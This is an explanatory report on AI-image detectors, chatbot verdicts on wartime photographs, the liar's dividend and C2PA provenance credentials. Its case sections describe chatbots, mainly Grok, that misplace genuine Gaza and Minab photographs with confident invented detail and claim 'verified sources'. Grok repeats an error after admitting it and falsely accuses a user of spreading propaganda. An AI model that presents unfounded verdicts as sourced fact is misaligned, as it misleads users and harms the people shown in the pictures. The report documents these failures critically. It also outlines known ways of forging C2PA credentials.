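A dedicated AI-image detector avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use a conversation or a search. Its developers train a network on labelled photographs and AI-generated images to give the AI images high scores. The detector then classifies any image that scores above a threshold, often 0.5, as AI-generated. In one common research set-up, used in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026), the photographs come from the research collection ImageNet and all the AI-generated training images come from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers then test the detector on images from eight generators.

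The network learns whatever separates the photographs from the fakes in its training data, which may have little to do with AI. If the photographs are more heavily compressed, for instance, it can score well by recognising compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that such compression and resolution shortcuts distorted results on GenImage, a widely used test with images from eight generators.

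Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tried to remove the shortcuts. They matched real and AI images by subject and quality, used 42 generators, and made copies with 35 kinds of processing, including blur, noise and repeated compression. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector RINE scored 0.97 on GenImage, 0.55 on the hardest REALIS images and 0.44 on processed copies of them. After the researchers retrained several detectors on their own data, the best scored 0.75 on the processed images.

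Processing also hurt general vision-language models, whose median AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.54. On processed images, conventional detectors generally missed more fakes and raised more false alarms, while the vision-language model in the same comparison labelled more images as AI-generated, whether they were or not. This is a serious weakness for an assistant, because pictures from social media and messaging apps have often been compressed several times.

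The threshold also causes errors. On images from one recent generator, a detector in Gushchin and colleagues' study ranked the images well, with an AUC of about 0.92, but caught only 35% of the fakes at the standard threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector* shows that a single adjustment can help, raising one detector's average accuracy from 91% to 97%. However, the researchers fitted that adjustment on a sample of the test images, and nobody has such a sample for a newly released generator.

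Older accuracy figures need the same caution. Deepfake-Eval-2024, an early test on material from social media, used 759 real images and 1,191 fakes collected in 2024. According to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), three retrained open-source detectors scored between 61% and 69% on it, and the best commercial one scored 82%. Better tuning later brought a simple open-source detector to 81%. Open detectors have since lost much of that accuracy on newer fakes. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, the open detector RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025. The ten detectors that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 caught 28% of circulating fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of photographs.

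Researchers disagree about whether dedicated detectors still beat general models. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that general models are worse than specialist detectors at simply sorting real from fake. Yu and colleagues and *The Synthetic Media Shift* found the opposite on images that had circulated online, but they tested research detectors, not commercial ones. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) compared commercial services, general models and open-source detectors on 100 difficult images. Commercial services typically did best, general models came next, and most open-source detectors came last. Only 21 of the images were real, too few for a good estimate of false alarms. But Yang and colleagues also found that a commercial detector did best on fake documents. The detector, Hive, caught 75% of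 the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the real documents, which was better than any general model they tested.

Edits are difficult for every kind of detector. When someone uses AI to change a small part of a photograph, most of the picture still comes from a camera. In 17 of Yu and colleagues' 20 pairs of edited and original pictures, most of the systems accepted both versions as real. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes an altered picture that the White House posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis. Most detectors classified it as real. Across more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots, the newspaper found that the tools recognised real images more reliably than fakes. Some also accepted AI-generated audio as real, although they all correctly identified a recording of a reporter reading an AI-written text.

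### NewsGuard's audit of five detectors

For NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors that the public can use. They took 15 authentic images of the Iran war from news organisations and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make a lightly edited and a heavily edited version of each. They asked for better lighting and a blurred background in the light edit, and a change of meaning, such as a missile striking a ship, in the heavy one. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

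| Tool | Authentic images called AI | Lightly edited images called AI | Heavily altered images called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% (6 of 15) | 93% | 80% (12 of 15) |
| ZeroGPT | 20% (3 of 15) | 80% | 93% (14 of 15) |
| AI or Not | 7% (1 of 15) | 87% | 100% (15 of 15) |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | unclear: the audit gives both "nine" of 15 and 73.33% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% (5 of 15) |

The tools gave 75 verdicts on authentic images, and ten (13.33%) were false alarms. With only 15 images per tool, these rates are rough. A tool that made no mistakes here could still raise false alarms on around 20% of authentic images in wider use. But ScamAI's six errors are hard to reconcile with the 95.3% accuracy its website advertises.

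AI or Not flagged every heavily altered image, but it also flagged 87% of the lightly edited ones. Sightengine didn't flag most of the light edits, but it missed two-thirds of the heavy ones. None of the tools could reliably distinguish a cosmetic change from one that made the picture misleading, and not all of their makers expect them to. ScamAI's co-founder Dennis Ng told NewsGuard that even a minor enhancement leaves traces of AI editing, which his tool would still report. Sightengine's founder David Lissmyr said its basic model looks for images that are entirely AI-made or heavily edited.

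When a detector flags a light edit, users can take the result as proof that the scene never happened, as some did with Hive's result for a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu.

At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so checking several tools would not have settled the matter for most of them. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, attributed false alarms to resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Detectors may therefore be least reliable on the photographs that people most want to check.

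### What an assistant gains and loses by calling a detector

An assistant that repeats a detector's verdict inherits all of its errors and can make them more persuasive. Lin and colleagues warn that a language model connected to an outside detector may learn to imitate the detector's predictions instead of examining the image. Some researchers deliberately separate the two tasks. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, a separate system decides the verdict and the language model only puts it into words. If the detector is wrong, the user receives a fluent explanation of an error and may mistake it for a second opinion.

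A detector can still help as one piece of evidence among several, because detectors and general models often miss different fakes. In Yu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed, and a detector called B-Free caught 79 of the fakes that Gemini missed. An assistant that flagged an image whenever either Gemini or B-Free did would have caught about 73% of the fakes, up from 60% for Gemini alone. Its false alarm rate would have risen from 1.6% to at most 4.7%.

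That pairing works well because B-Free raises few false alarms. Another detector in the study, CO-SPY, wrongly flagged 26% of the photographs, and an assistant that flagged everything CO-SPY did would wrongly flag at least as many. Yu and colleagues tested 80 pairings of a visual detector and a general model, flagging an image if either one did. Only 35 pairings had higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone.

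Cropping a post down to the image made most general models miss more fakes, but it helped eight of the ten visual detectors. An assistant would do better to send the detector the cropped image and read the whole post itself.

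## What harm does a confident wrong verdict do?

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how people use it, but an error rate counts every wrong verdict equally. Little harm is done when someone misjudges a picture and scrolls on. The harm is greater when people repeat the verdict as proof that a reported atrocity is a hoax or that a newspaper has deceived its readers.

### The graves in Minab

At the start of March 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. He said they were for more than 160 girls killed at a school in Minab. When users asked chatbots about the picture, Gemini placed it in Turkey in 2023 and Grok placed it in Jakarta in 2021.

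Satellite images and other footage confirmed that the image showed Minab. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, used a reverse image search to find Araghchi's post and a copy Reuters had published on 2 March. It also found four photographs of the burial site that the Iranian embassy in India had posted, and matched one to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. None of this required special access. The two chatbots had also contradicted each other, but only someone who asked both would have noticed.

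On 3 March, Supriya Shrinate, a spokesperson for India's Congress party, shared the photograph. Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports the rival BJP, wrongly replied that it showed Indonesia during Covid. His reply drew more than 600,000 views. The next day he gave the same answer to the journalist Rajdeep Sardesai, who had posted a different photograph of the same site. Jha's claim fits Grok's answer, but Alt News did not establish where he got it.

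Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some accounts in the Iranian diaspora opposition immediately called the photograph AI-generated. The claims that it came from Turkey, Jakarta or an image generator contradict one another, but people could deny the photograph without agreeing on where it came from.

People had some reason to doubt the photograph, because it came from a government with a long record of lying about violence and the fabricated funeral picture was circulating in the same period. But the chatbots did not help users tell the two apart. In Full Fact's trial, Grok accepted the funeral picture as real, so someone who relied on Grok could have believed the fabricated picture and rejected the real photograph of the graves.

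Grok also misplaced video from the school. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined genuine footage of crowds in front of the destroyed building after the strike. A viral post on X attributed the footage to an attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok had also linked it to a 2014 attack on a school there, although footage from Peshawar looks entirely different.

### Hungry children in Gaza

In the summer of 2025, Grok misidentified several news agency photographs of hungry children in Gaza. Later accounts often run them together.

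| What the photograph shows | Where Grok placed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A girl pleading for food in Gaza City on 26 July, by Abdel Kareem Hana for the Associated Press | Iraq, August 2014 | Users called the picture misinformation |
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, in the Shati refugee camp on 23 July, by Jehad Alshrafi for the Associated Press | Yemen, 2016 | Users repeated the claim under a post by US Senator Bernie Sanders |
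| A starving child in July, by Omar al-Qattaa for AFP | Yemen, 2016 | Users accused the French newspaper Libération of manipulation |
| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, in Gaza City on 2 August, by Omar al-Qattaa for AFP | Yemen, October 2018 | Users accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation |

AFP did not name the child in the picture that Libération published. It may be Yazan again, because al-Qattaa also photographed him, according to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, quoted in Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*.

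Grok gave detailed but inconsistent answers about the picture of the girl pleading for food. One reply, recorded by DW's *Fact check* (2025), dated it to 10 August 2014. Another dated it to 11 August and credited Reuters photographer Rodi Said. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found that Said had not taken the picture, though he had photographed Yazidi refugees that month, including a girl of similar age and features.

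One user asked Grok whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account that posted it was spreading propaganda. Grok said the picture was from 2014, citing Reuters and "multiple fact-checks", and added that the misattribution fit propaganda tactics, though it called the intent unclear. The account had described the photograph correctly, so Grok's mistake about the image also led to a false accusation against the person who shared it.

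Grok's corrections did not last. Early on 28 July, after other users objected, it correctly identified the photograph as one Hana had taken in Gaza two days before. About 30 hours later, it was again firmly identifying the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq. By then people had repeated its false claim on Facebook, where readers were unlikely to see a later correction on X.

Sanders posted the photographs of Yazan to show that Netanyahu was wrong to say there was no starvation in Gaza. A user asked Grok only what year they were from. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Grok named the wrong year and a hospital in Yemen, then added that the images "do not depict current events in Gaza". The Associated Press's own picture library gives the correct date and place.

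Grok's answer cut short a legitimate discussion of why Yazan was so thin. He reportedly has a genetic disease as well as malnutrition, and some pro-Israel accounts argued that illness explained how thin such children were. VRT reported that the children's exact condition could not be determined from the evidence, but that medical experts thought a combination of illness and malnutrition likely.

Both Grok and Le Chat gave wrong answers about Mariam, whose weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine, her mother told AFP. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl. When challenged, Grok replied that it based its answers on "verified sources". It eventually admitted the mistake, then repeated it the next day. When AFP tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that is partly trained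 on AFP's articles, it also placed Mariam in Yemen.

### A percentage as proof of death

During the 2026 Iran war, rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café to show that he was alive. Users ran the clip through the detector Hive, which labelled it "likely to be AI-Generated" with a score of 96.9%. Anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts circulated the result as proof that he was dead.

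Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other images and videos from the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly, and this seems to have triggered the detector, as some light edits did in NewsGuard's audit. Hive did not respond to their questions.

The 96.9% figure referred, at most, to whether the clip looked AI-made, but people attached it to the claim that Netanyahu was dead. Even a correct finding of AI editing would not have supported that claim, because a politician's staff can retouch a genuine video and a living politician can publish a synthetic one. People can easily screenshot a figure with a decimal place, and a layperson will struggle to dispute it.

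Netanyahu could answer the charge much more easily than the families in Gaza could, because a prime minister can appear again in front of other people's cameras.

### When a chatbot vouches for a fake

eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* describes a video that circulated in 2025 and seemed to show a giant anaconda swimming in the Amazon. Grok called the video "genuine" and cited scientific expeditions. AFP's fact-checkers in Latin America found that it was AI-generated, and noted that many users had cited Grok's assessment as evidence that it was real.

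Believing in an oversized snake harms few people, but as in the cases from Gaza, the chatbot added supporting detail and users then quoted the chatbot. Grok made errors on a far more serious subject during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025. It identified old footage from Khartoum's airport as a missile strike on Nur Khan, a Pakistani airbase, and said that a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's military response. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and false reports of successful strikes can add to public pressure for retaliation.

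False endorsements can also distort the historical record. In September 2026, an AI-generated image of Welles Crowther circulated. Crowther helped save at least a dozen people in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 and died when the South Tower collapsed. *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet* (Novak, 2026) reports that chatbots insisted the picture was real. Crowther's rescues are well documented, so a reader who trusts the image still learns something true about him. But it adds an invented scene to the photographs from that day, and later readers may find it harder to tell them apart.

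### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes are convincing fabricated recordings of real people. In their paper *Deep Fakes*, circulated in 2018 and published in 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that once the public knows such fakes are possible, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly call it fabricated to escape blame. They called this benefit the liar's dividend. It therefore grows as people learn about deepfakes, and even well-meant public warnings can increase it.

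*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the best-known test of this idea, reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation.

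One type of statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, which the researchers call informational uncertainty. The other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters, which they call oppositional rallying. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined the four ratings and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists commonly treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

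| How participants saw the scandal | Effect of stressing uncertainty | Effect of blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

The effect on text reports is large enough to matter. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read only a report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a claim that it was misinformation. The claims worked on the politician's own side, independents and supporters of the other party.

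The claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss, and call the result somewhat reassuring. But that may have been changing by the second video experiment, which found the only significant effect on video. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The second experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, which may have made partisan appeals more effective. Both experiments took place before cheap, realistic AI video was widely available, so they are weak evidence of how viewers would respond in 2026.

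It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fakes, since politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes. In a separate experiment, politicians who called a true story misinformation won more support than those who apologised, by 0.10 standard deviations. But their advantage over those who simply denied the story was only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The result leaves open whether talk of fakes makes denial much more effective.

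The claims also did not reliably change what people believed. In the last experiment, which used the clearest question, 44% of participants who saw no response believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who read a claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments found no clear effect on belief. Some participants may have supported the politician more for fighting back, whether or not they believed the remark was real.

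None of the experiments used still photographs, which were at issue in the Minab and Gaza disputes. The reports concerned embarrassing remarks by American politicians, not killings or famine. The study therefore shows that calling true reports fake can benefit a politician, but it gives only indirect guidance about wartime pictures.

### What a chatbot's verdict might add

No published study appears to have measured how much more believable a denial becomes when a chatbot or detector wrongly supports it. Participants in Schiff and colleagues' experiments heard from accused politicians, who had an obvious motive to lie. Grok seems to have no stake in the matter, and anyone can link to its reply or share a screenshot. A false verdict from it might therefore make a denial more convincing, especially to people who distrust both sides.

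That appearance of neutrality can be misleading. When Grok made the Gaza errors, its published instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Adam Berry, an AI specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that this might have contributed to the error about the girl, though he said it was hard to know. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher, told AFP that Grok's biases closely match Elon Musk's views. But Le Chat made the same mistake about Mariam, so a political slant is not needed to explain it.

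Chatbots also answer much faster than fact-checkers. Hana took his photograph on 26 July 2025, and by the early hours of 28 July Grok had given the wrong location for it, been challenged and corrected itself. DW published its check on 1 August. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a fabricated image can succeed without surviving verification if it creates an "interval of doubt" while people are forming their first impressions. A false dismissal can work in the same way, because readers may see it under the original post days before a careful correction appears on another website.

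Someone who dislikes a chatbot's verdict can also easily ask again or try another chatbot. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photograph, and Copilot said there was not enough evidence. Anyone with a side to defend could have picked the answer that suited them. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph may likewise get a chatbot to call it fake, and can then quote that answer accurately.

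The liar Chesney and Citron describe knows that the recording is genuine, but many of the users who repeated Grok's claim about Yemen probably believed they were correcting misinformation. Their good faith may make the denial more persuasive.

A chatbot's false verdict could add little to existing denial. Diaspora accounts called the Minab graves AI-generated without relying on a chatbot, and committed partisans might have rejected the pictures from Gaza anyway. Counting the people who quote a verdict does not measure how many changed their minds because of it. An experiment could isolate the verdict's effect by showing everyone the same genuine photograph and the same denial, and also showing half of them a chatbot's false verdict.

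Such an experiment seems worth running because, according to a summary of work by Schiff and colleagues, another experiment found that fact-checking could eliminate the gains from the liar's dividend. An assistant that correctly confirms an authentic recording might therefore protect it from a false denial. If the assistant wrongly rejects the recording, it gives readers who came for a fact-check a reason to believe the denial.

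### The burden on witnesses

shirin anlen of WITNESS, an organisation that defends video and photographic evidence of human rights abuses, uses the term "ambient uncertainty" for a general doubt that AI creates about everything people see in wartime. In this condition, people can dismiss a picture without finding anything wrong with it, because they know that it could be fake. Alimardani, who also works at WITNESS, and Rigot argue that this gives every party to a war a licence to reject documented evidence. The burden of proof then moves to the people in the pictures.

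Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They had noticed garbled words, such as "pealistic", on a blanket in one of his photographs. Alimardani and Rigot point out that cheap textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) found that people kept calling Ismail fake however much proof he posted. An AI assistant that treats garbled lettering as a sign of AI could make the same mistake as these users.

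Some witnesses cannot offer more proof. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, contacts in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement. The pictures show only the ground, because raising a phone higher might have attracted attention. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests. A photograph like this has no landmark or street sign to match against a map, and the photographer cannot safely come forward to confirm it. An assistant would have little evidence to judge it by, and a reply that the picture "cannot be matched to any known event" could sound like an accusation.

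People can also create doubt deliberately. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. Others then circulated the altered photograph as supposed proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An assistant that correctly called the extra leg fake but did not mention the genuine original could have helped them.

The evidence for ambient uncertainty comes mainly from cases and interviews, which cannot show how common it is. In related experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that trust in the media was no lower when a politician made a false claim of misinformation than when the politician said nothing. But they tested only one or two exposures, while people in a war may meet such claims every day for months. Trust was also already low. In most of the experiments, fewer than a third of those who saw no denial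 said they trusted the media.

### Which error is worse?

One reason to treat false dismissals as worse is that there may be only one photograph of a killing, while anyone can generate another fake. Calling a real picture fake also tends to hurt the people shown in it, who have often suffered already, and makes whoever published it look like a liar. Those people may have no way to reply to a chatbot's answer under someone else's post.

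The two Minab pictures add another reason, because endorsing the fake one did less damage to people's understanding of the event than rejecting the real one. A user who believed the fabricated funeral photograph would still have been right that the strike killed children, while one who believed that the real graves were in Jakarta might have concluded that the deaths were propaganda.

A fake about a real atrocity can do its worst damage after someone exposes it. In April 2026 the commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January killings. BBC Verify and Full Fact debunked it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this gave the Iranian government a discredited fake it could use to cast doubt on all the genuine evidence. An assistant that vouches for such a picture helps it spread further before it is exposed, which can later lead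 people to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

False endorsements can also cause direct harm, as when a user sends money to a fraudster because an assistant said an invented photograph was real. The error then harms the person who asked the question. Waiting a day before donating to a genuine appeal usually does less harm than funding a scam, although the delay also matters for a family like Ismail's.

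Even when an assistant is right that a video is real, saying so can lead people to trust a deceptive message. A video from May 2025 showed people cheering as they waited for food at an aid site in Rafah run by the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage real, but they consider it deceptive because its message was that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. An assistant that replied only "this is real" would have corrected the claim that the video was AI-generated, but it might have led people to believe that message.

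Which error does more harm depends on the case. When the material documents violence, calling real evidence fake usually seems worse, because the evidence is hard to replace and the people it shows can rarely defend it. When someone is about to act on a picture, calling a fake one real is often worse. Sometimes either error can be fatal. During the strikes on Iran in June 2025, AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside real evacuation warnings, and many Iranians distrusted the real ones. Someone told by an assistant that a genuine warning was fake might have stayed in a building that was about to be bombed, while someone told that a fake warning was real might have fled a safe place for a dangerous one.

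## What can signed provenance metadata prove?

A photographer who expects people to call a picture fake can use a camera that signs the file when it takes the picture. Human rights groups wanted this long before AI images became convincing. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS and the developers of the Guardian Project began building such tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as falsified. Camera makers now sign files using C2PA, an open standard maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and AI companies use it to mark what their tools generate.

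A C2PA record can show which company's product signed the record of a file's history, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since then. It cannot show that a caption is true or that nobody staged the scene.

### What the record contains

The current version of the specification, 2.4, dates from April 2026. Its basic unit is the manifest, which the public knows as a Content Credential. A manifest holds assertions, which are statements about the file. Assertions can cover the device that captured the file, the time and place of capture, later edits and any use of AI.

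The software that writes the manifest also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so a checking tool can recompute the hash to check whether the picture still matches its record. The software then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, and the test fails if someone has altered the manifest.

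A forger can create keys too, so the checking tool also needs to know whose key it is. The signer attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular product. The coalition publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a product must pass a security evaluation to get a certificate from one of these authorities, and the certificate records how demanding that evaluation was. The programme began with two levels of evaluation. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, reported in *Raising the bar for trust* that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one.

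The signer is normally a company, such as Google, Sony or OpenAI, and the core standard has no field for the photographer's name. Trusting a credential therefore means trusting that company to have built a product that records the truth.

### One photograph from camera to website

If a photographer had photographed the fire near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026 with a Pixel 10, the phone would have written and signed a manifest as it saved the picture. A checking tool would show Google as the signer, a camera as the source and 8 March as the date, and would list no edits.

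The photographer then crops and brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard. C2PA recommends a new manifest for significant events, such as an export, instead of one for every adjustment. The program lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", checks its credential and stores the result in the new manifest. The checking tool now shows the editing company as the latest signer, with the list of edits and the phone's record beneath it. But the tool relies on the editing program's stored result for the original photograph, because the new file does not contain the original pixels needed to test the phone's hash again.

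A newspaper can add another manifest when it publishes the picture, and a reader's tool would then show the newspaper's signature above the other two. Several broadcasters have tried this. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* includes examples from Germany's WDR and Canada's CBC.

Suppose someone downloads the newspaper's file and sends it on as a picture of Tel Aviv. If the file is intact, the credential still passes every test. The date would not expose the false caption, because the attack it described happened around the same time. The location might, if the photographer chose to record it. But in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The phone stores the location outside the part of the file that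 the hash covers, so that people can remove it later. An assistant should not repeat a location from a credential as proven unless the signature protects it.

Similarly, a credential could have shown that a camera recorded the cheering crowd at the Rafah aid site, but not whether the video misrepresented Palestinian opinion.

If the person posts the picture on a social network instead, the network will probably delete the manifest, and the checking tool will find nothing in the file. The standard allows a tool to recover the manifest from a copy stored online, using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a code calculated from how the picture looks). This works only if the signer stored a copy and the tool looks for it. According to Google, Gemini does not support credentials stored apart from the file.

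### What each result allows an assistant to say

The Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source software classifies manifests as invalid, valid or trusted, according to docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*. "Valid" means that the manifest is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks. Only "trusted" means that the certificate also traces back to an authority on a trust list. Anyone could therefore produce a "valid" credential with a certificate they made themselves, and an assistant that repeated the word "valid" to users would mislead them.

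| What the tool finds | What the assistant can say | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted credential from a camera | "According to a record signed by Google, a Pixel phone took this on 8 March, and there are no recorded edits." | The caption is true, or the scene was not staged |
| Trusted credential from an AI generator | "According to a record signed by OpenAI, its tools generated this image." | The event never happened |
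| Broken or untrusted credential | "This file has a record of its origin, but I can't rely on it." | The picture is fake |
| No credential | "I found no record of where this file came from. Most genuine photographs have none." | Anything about whether AI made it |

A credential from an AI generator usually proves that AI was involved, because the company normally signs the file on its own servers. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider such servers much harder to tamper with than a device in its owner's hands.

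Even so, people can misuse an accurate AI credential. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a real photograph into an AI editor and changes a trivial detail. The credential then correctly records the use of AI, and the attacker can present it as proof that the photograph is fake. An assistant that shortened the record to "AI was used" would help the attacker. Assistants should name the edit and, where the manifest includes them, show the edited area and a thumbnail of the original. Gemini came closer to this in Google's May 2026 demonstration of its checking feature. According to Beebom Gadgets (2026), it reported that a Pixel camera had taken the picture and that someone had later edited it with generative AI.

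Broken credentials often have innocent causes. Google's list includes an editing program that failed to update the record and a bug in the app that wrote it. Credentials can also fail because they are old. Gemini accepts only credentials from version 2.2 of the standard onwards, made by products on the coalition's list. The coalition froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, and checking tools may still accept credentials that depend on it, but only as legacy ones. One of the CBC pictures in IPTC's examples has an older certificate that no longer validates. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of the standard that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An assistant that treated "invalid" as a sign of forgery would wrongly dismiss both images.

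Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 justified high confidence about a file's origin and edits. In all 20, the file's hash matched a signed manifest, which was either attached to the file or recovered through a watermark. They recommend that public tools consider showing only such results, because people tend to read too much into weaker ones. A website can display nothing in the other 40 cases, but an assistant has to reply to the person who asked, so its wording for "no record" matters more.

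### When a trusted signature is wrong

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within weeks the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken, and he used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service in September and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so photographers who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof.

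After Nikon withdrew the certificates, cameras that already had one could keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools checked for withdrawn certificates only if the user changed a setting. Golaszewski and colleagues date the withdrawal to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's tool still reported the signature on an AI image from the camera as valid, while another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. An assistant's answer would therefore have depended on which tool it called. Neither tool showed that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate.

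Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign the wrong picture without breaking any cryptography. The coalition's FAQ calls faking a credential infeasible because a forger would have to break modern cryptography. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, reports that people can also get Android phones, including Pixels with the highest security rating, to sign files their cameras never took.

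A forger can also use a working camera to photograph a fake on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this because it can check whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat display. Developers raised the same objection to Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the phone signs the raw data at the sensor, and that Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result. Signing this early leaves less opportunity to swap the picture inside the phone, but it does not show what was in front of the lens. Apple also uses its own design instead of C2PA, so a tool built for Content Credentials may not recognise its signatures.

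Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a credential's timestamp without detection. They conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. They say C2PA 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested, but version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

Their conclusion is reasonable if it means that a credential should never be the only evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring credentials altogether. A camera credential makes a casual fake much less likely, because most people who post an old video with a new caption will not attack a phone's security to support it. A government or an army with a reason to invent an atrocity might make the effort. The more consequential the picture, the more an assistant should look for confirmation from other photographs and witnesses, even when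 the signature is valid.

### Why most files arrive without a record

Even when a tool writes a credential, the file can easily lose it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credential when saved with the site's download button but lost it when saved with the browser's "Save as" command. The user would see no difference between the two copies.

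Social networks remove credentials on a much larger scale. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

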